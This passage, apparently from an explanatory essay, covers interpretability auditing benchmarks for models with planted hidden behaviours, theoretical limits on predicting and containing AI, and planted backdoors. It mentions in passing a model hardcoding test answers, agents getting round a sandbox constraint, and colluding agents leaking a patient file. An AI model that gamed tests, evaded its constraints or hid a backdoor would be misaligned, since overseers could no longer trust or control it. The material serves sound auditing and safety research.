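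The comparison isn't entirely fair to the white-box tools. Tool output didn't count towards the 25,000-token limit, so one call to a leading black-box tool could give the investigator 100 extra replies. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle only analysed activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, so they might miss a behaviour that appears only when a user works at Anthropic.

The leading black-box score also partly reflects how the researchers trained the models. The tool that has a model continue raw text found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents, which are themselves raw text. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and undergone KTO training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

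Pando is better for testing whether a tool adds information, because every method gets the same ten answers, while AuditBench is better for testing whether an investigator can turn a tool's output into a discovery. Their results conflict less than the headline findings suggest, because neither found much benefit from the logit lens or sparse autoencoders, and AuditBench did not test gradient attribution, the only type of internal method that helped in Pando.

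### Do explanations help people?

AI models read the tools' output in both benchmarks, and people might use it differently. Hase and Bansal had people predict a model's behaviour with and without explanations in 2020, and Colin and colleagues ran controlled user studies of explanations in 2022. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* is more recent, but it tested explanations that the model wrote itself, so it provides little evidence about interpretability tools.

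Auditing games test how well people can investigate a model using interpretability tools. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one from 2025 in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. This shows that people can succeed at such investigations, but not which tool was responsible. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

Human studies are hard to scale, so researchers increasingly replace human participants with AI models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model with the same architecture as the original to predict the original's outputs, and measures how much explanations improve those predictions.

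Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, object that a capable student can learn things from the training data that the explanation never supplied. They instead turn the explanation directly into a formula,

prediction = α₀ + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …

where α₀ is a constant and each c is the effect that the explanation attributes to one feature. For a loan application, this would mean adding up the stated effects of income, debt and so on. If the explanation is good, the total should be close to the model's actual output for applicants it hasn't covered. The researchers tested this on models of tabular data, not language models, and acknowledge that it measures what a formula can extract, not what a person can understand.

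The form of an explanation also affects how well it helps predict behaviour. Hong and Roth told an AI judge which parts of a passage had most influenced a model's answer. The judge predicted other answers better when they named whole sentences than when they named individual words or both. Fluent wording did not guarantee better predictions. A tool might therefore do badly in a test partly because its output is hard to use.

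### Small models, artificial rules and useful hints

Model size is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because AuditBench found similar results for the logit lens and autoencoders in models about 35 times larger than the two-billion-parameter model. A model that small may still be a poor guide to the largest systems. Developers may also have better tools for their own models, and neither benchmark tests those tools.

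Artificial behaviours could bias the results in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, which would make a hidden behaviour easier to find than one that developed naturally. The training may also damage the model, which could make the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) found that some of the Pando models had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

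This weakens the negative result for the logit lens, though it is a correlation and doesn't show that the tool would beat observation on an undamaged model. Zhong and colleagues had also mixed ordinary text into the training. With one of two mixtures, the logit lens scored 4.4 points higher than observation alone, but they tested only 60 models and found no significant benefit overall.

Testing behaviours that nobody planted is the best reply to the objection about artificial rules. Karvonen and colleagues tested the odd behaviours their software had found in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences.

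None of the three tools improved the predictor model's predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the instructions. Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

The tools changed Opus's answers, but they misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

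The researchers excluded activation patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene might effectively run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The test therefore does not cover these interventions, which provide the best evidence of causes inside a model.

Defenders of interpretability can also argue that a tool is valuable if it suggests what to investigate, even if average scores don't rise. For example, with the model that was sceptical of AI laws, features about AI governance and regulation led Haiku to ask the right questions. The researchers had also used that model to tune their tools, so this result may overstate how well the tools work.

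A hint is only useful if the investigator recognises it, though. One model hardcoded the answers to programming tests, and the autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems. Haiku still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. A stronger investigator might have followed that lead. Haiku also wasted time on false leads, because the model often confessed to faults it didn't have when the researchers steered it towards honesty.

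### Judging a tool by the decisions it improves

Orgad and colleagues propose a broader standard, under which interpretability research is actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability. They want proposed actions to be concrete, and they want researchers to test whether those actions work. They also want interpretability methods compared with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and further training, because comparing them only with one another amounts to "grading on a curve".

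A tool could meet this standard without improving prediction scores. For example, a radiologist might reject a diagnosis after learning that it depended on a clinically irrelevant feature. But the radiologist would need to know that the explanation was right, and Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance.

They also argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability. They question whether black-box tests alone can find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. An auditor could ask millions of questions without typing the trigger. This is a good reason to develop interpretability tools, but it isn't evidence that current tools would find the backdoor.

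The researcher David Bau defends curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will become useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that not every study needs an immediate application. But an auditor choosing a tool today has less reason to wait for a technique to become useful.

For that auditor, the time and money needed to run the model again may matter most. Anyone with the weights can usually ask a small model far more than ten questions, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that running their edited prompts would be easier than predicting the results. Their automated investigations, which run edited prompts, cost about $1 to $2 each. Internal methods are more likely to be worthwhile when a run takes hours, the behaviour is very rare, or nobody knows what to ask.

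The main methods differ in what they require and how they fail. The figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying old conversations | Past conversations and the new model | Very large numbers of new replies | Right direction for 12 of 13 large changes in harmful content | Calculator hacking forecast too low by a factor of about 21 |
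| Asking the model about itself | Ordinary chat | A few questions | Some correlation with behaviour (0.24) when it saw the exact test items | No better than asking about AI agents in general |
| Reading the chain of thought | Full reasoning text | A second model to read it | Monitors did better with it than with actions alone | Can omit the real cause, or be too short to help |
| Editing the prompt and rerunning | Ordinary chat | $1–2 per automated investigation | One error fell from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30 (Karvonen and colleagues) | Tests only the causes that someone thinks of |
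| Automated questioning | Control over raw text or the start of replies | Up to 100 replies per call | Success rose from 35.5% to 58.0% (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Almost no gain on the hardest models |
| Probe on the prompt | Activations | Labelled examples of each kind of task | AUROC of 0.881 for whether code would work | Can fail on new kinds of task |
| Gradient attribution | Weights | An extra backward calculation for each input | 3 to 5 points more accurate without honest explanations (Zhong and colleagues) | Finds the relevant facts but not the full rule |
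| Activation patching | Weights | Many repeated runs | Switched the rhyme in about 75% to 90% of completions | Can miss causes that several components share |
| Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs | Weights and a separately trained network | Training, labelling and expert time | Predicted interventions that changed a planned rhyme | No reliable gain in Pando |
| Activation oracles | Weights and a second trained model | Training and many queries | Found one hidden behaviour in 14 of 16 runs (Sheshadri and colleagues) | No gain on naturally occurring behaviours (Karvonen and colleagues) |

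## Which limits on prediction would remain with full access?

Most forecasters work with partial information, such as a few replies, part of the reasoning, or a tool's description of some activations. A forecaster with full access, including the weights, the harness's code and every activation, could run an exact copy of the system and see what it does, which no probe can match.

### Running an exact copy

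Suppose an agent is about to reorganise a company's database. A forecaster runs a copy of the agent with the same prompt and random seed, on a machine that rounds numbers the same way, and reads the output. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that a model that samples at random is equivalent to a deterministic one that receives the random draws as extra input. A forecaster who has the seed can therefore exceed the noise ceiling.

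Running a copy of the system takes as much computation as running the original. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines predicting a machine as finding its result faster than the machine does, so running a copy doesn't count as prediction under that definition. The copy is still useful because the operator can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, before letting the original act. But the sandbox has to contain a faithful copy of the system's database, and the forecaster has to know the prompt in advance.

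A better forecast would take less computation than a full run or cover many inputs at once. Several theorems limit how far this is possible, though people often overstate what the theorems prove.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could use it to write another program, G, which takes a program's code and runs H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. G runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". H's answer is therefore wrong when G is given its own code, so H can't exist.

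In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. A question about the code itself can still be easy to answer. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any person. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T and then harms people if T finishes. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether a program will harm people would solve the halting problem. They conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible.

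The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must work for every program, and an operator usually has one particular system to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this objection and points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

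Alfonseca and colleagues extend a limit on predicting all programs to a single AI by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is possible in principle, but coding agents already write and run their own programs. Franco and Gershenson explain that restricting an agent to approved tools doesn't prevent this if one of the tools is an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives.

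The ability to run any program is a poor sign of danger, though. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that a language model that keeps reading its own output can carry out any algorithm, given a suitable prompt. It also shows that even untrained models with random weights can do this, so assuming that a system can run any program doesn't distinguish a superintelligence from a network that has learned nothing.

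A program can also be safe in practice even if nobody can prove that it is safe forever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Whether it ever opens the safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians haven't proved, though they have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion even numbers a second would take about 63 years to get that far, so the safe will stay shut if an operator stops the program after an hour.

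Any time limit makes the question decidable, because the checker can run the program until the limit. Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result for agents with limited context, limits on the size of stored values, and tools that time out. A deterministic agent of this kind must eventually stop or return to an earlier context, after which it repeats itself. Simulation can therefore always determine what the agent requests, although it may take far too long.

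The number of possible inputs is a more serious obstacle. gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so there are about 10⁵³⁰³ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A forecaster can test the model on any one of them, but can't test them all to show that the model never reveals a password.

Undecidability has little to do with the forecasting errors researchers have measured so far. OpenAI's worst forecast, for calculator hacking, concerned replies of finite length and probably failed because of a software problem. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate for detecting harmful machines arbitrarily small, though never zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that people use their phones every day without proof that opening an app won't launch nuclear missiles.

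A checker can also avoid errors by sometimes declining to answer. Pérez-Acle suggests that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must block. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from operations that developers have already proved to be aligned. Both approaches would restrict what a system can do, and neither paper shows how to apply its approach to a large language model.

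### Are there shortcuts?

For some processes, the only way to learn the result may be to carry out every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility. It differs from undecidability because the process may finish and give a clear answer. It also differs from chaos, in which small errors in measuring the starting point grow until they make the forecast useless. An irreducible process would be slow to predict even if its starting point were known perfectly.

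Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that always correctly predicts whether a program will do something forbidden within T steps must itself take roughly T steps on some program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker forecast. If the checker finishes early, the program has time to do this within the T steps, so the forecast is wrong. A checker that is much faster on every program than running it in a sandbox must therefore make mistakes or leave some cases undecided.

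This limit concerns the worst case, in which someone has designed a program to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs aren't much like the ones coding agents write, so it is unclear how often the problem would arise in practice.

Researchers have also looked for shortcuts by experiment. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) tried to predict the outputs of very small Turing machines, simple theoretical computers, from their earlier outputs. The study covered every machine with three states and two symbols, and a sample of those with four states. The attempt failed for some sequences, but that doesn't prove that no shortcut exists.

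Nobody appears to have shown that any trained language model is irreducible. A proof would have to rule out every method of prediction faster than running the model, including ones nobody has thought of. There is also some evidence of shortcuts. Di Cicco's probe needed only one pass over the prompt to forecast whether a program would work, although it was often wrong and did not predict the program's text.

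A process can be irreducible in detail and still have predictable general features. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible ones. Similarly, a forecaster might predict that a model will refuse without knowing how it will word the refusal. This kind of forecast works less well when the outcome depends on a detail, for example when one wrong character in an agent's command deletes the wrong folder.

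### Predicting a stronger player

A chess beginner playing a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this combination after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. Its main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves.

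Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. At each turn, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect very different results. Suppose that at each of 40 turns you unknowingly give blunders a total probability of 10%. RandomBlue will blunder about four times, while Deep Blue hardly ever will. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it is probably a good move for reasons you missed, but if RandomBlue makes one, your chances of winning have probably improved.

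You can therefore know something about the outcome that you couldn't work out from your forecasts of the individual moves, but only if you know what the player is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win. The researchers who retrained GPT-4o on insecure code didn't know that it would become malicious, so a more skilled model's effect on users would not have been easier to predict.

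Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than any person, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that a person who could predict all of the system's decisions could also make those decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent.

This proof has a gap when the predictor has full access to the system. Someone who is bad at chess can still predict Deep Blue's moves by running a copy of it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by limiting the claim to predictions made "without machine aid". With that qualification, the argument shows that people can't work out all of a superior system's decisions in their heads. It doesn't rule out predicting some decisions, or using a computer to predict them.

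Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. Regan (2024) makes such forecasts with a chess model that gives each legal move a probability, based partly on strong chess programs' evaluations, and calculates margins of error for totals over many moves. If a player has an independent 2% chance of a serious mistake on each of 1,000 moves, a forecaster can expect between about 11 and 29 mistakes without knowing which moves they will be.

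Constraints can make behaviour predictable too. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics would rule out some futures even in a world dominated by AI. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects economic incentives to make competing systems partly predictable. Engineers can add other constraints, such as cutting an agent off from the network. A forecast based on such a constraint fails if the agent finds a way around it, as happened when OpenAI's test agents turned a software store into a message board.

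Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but that developers can still make it safer. The second claim is easier to defend, because the first assumes that safety requires exact prediction. An operator doesn't need to predict every move of a chess program to know that it can't withdraw money from a bank account.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

An AI system may read a forecast about itself and respond to it. Franco and Gershenson prove that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe mislabels at least one. That agent runs the program on its own description, then behaves safely if the label is "unsafe" and dangerously if it is "safe".

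Real systems needn't be so contrary. Let q be the forecast that a system reads and g(q) its behaviour rate after reading it. The forecast is accurate only if

g(q) = q

Suppose a help-desk agent grants 90% of disputed refunds when it hasn't seen a forecast of that rate. When a manager shows it a forecast q, it grants fewer refunds the higher q is, at a rate of g(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q. A forecast of 90% lowers the actual rate to 18%, but a forecast of 50% is exactly right. If the actual rate changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one accurate forecast exists. If the agent instead grants every refund when the forecast is below 50% and none otherwise, no accurate forecast exists.

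Hiding the forecast from the system doesn't work if the system can calculate it by running the forecaster. Pérez-Acle shows that to be right about every program of a certain size, a checker must use more memory than those programs do, apart from a fixed allowance. Otherwise, one of the programs could run the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts. A developer can therefore reduce this risk by using a forecaster that the system can't access or that is too large for it to run.

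Training creates a similar problem even if the system never reads the forecast, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they trained models to predict themselves. A developer who sees a forecast of frequent lying may also retrain the model to lie less, which would make the forecast wrong. The developer can still test the forecast by keeping an unchanged copy of the model and measuring how often that copy lies.

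### Inputs that don't exist yet

The weights determine how a model responds to each input, but they don't determine which inputs it will receive. If P(x) is the share of future inputs that will be x, the overall behaviour rate is

overall rate = Σ P(x) × rate(x)

With full access, a forecaster can measure how often a model shows a behavior on any input they can write down, though they have to do this for many wordings of the same request. They still have to guess how often each input will occur, which depends on users, news events and other software. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of prompts that use a new jailbreak. If the jailbreak grows from nothing to 1% of traffic, the overall rate triples to about 0.3%, although the model hasn't changed.

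Other agents make the inputs even harder to forecast. Franco and Gershenson report that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, if one agent can read medical records and another can send email, they can leak a patient's file by exchanging messages, even though neither could do so alone. Testing each agent separately would miss this unless the tester thought to include the other agent's messages.

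A forecaster with copies of all the agents can simulate them together. But outside a sandbox, agents also interact with people, websites and other companies' models, and nobody has copies of all of those.

### Planted behaviours that inspection can't find

A forecaster who studies a model's weights can still fail to find dangerous inputs before someone sends them, if a dishonest party trained the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making a tiny change to the application.

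They prove two main results, which apply to different models and different kinds of access:

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Models from certain training methods, including some networks with one hidden layer |
| What the inspector has | Answers to any queries they choose | The full model and its training data |
| What the inspector can't do in a reasonable time | Find an input on which the altered model differs from the original | Tell an altered model from an honestly trained one |
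| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time |

Cryptographers widely rely on such assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The results also don't apply to an inspector with unlimited computing power.

The white-box result matters most to a forecaster with full access, but its scope is narrow and excludes large language models trained in the usual way. The black-box result covers any classifier, but doesn't guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. Both results concern deliberately planted backdoors, so they don't show that behaviours a model learns in ordinary training are equally well hidden.

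The bank still has some protection under the theorem. The white-box backdoors depend on the company manipulating the random numbers used in training, so a bank that supplied those numbers and verified the training could prevent them. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that adds random noise to each application, but it works only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes can be. The backdoor hides which inputs trigger it, but a bank that already has an altered application can run a copy of the model on it and see that the model approves the loan.

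Attackers who can only tamper with training examples face stricter limits. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), the attacker adds examples whose labels teach the model to respond to a secret trigger. Kaneko proves that if the model can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with full access can learn it too, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker could not plant a rule that was too hard for the defender to learn. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor probably won't have.
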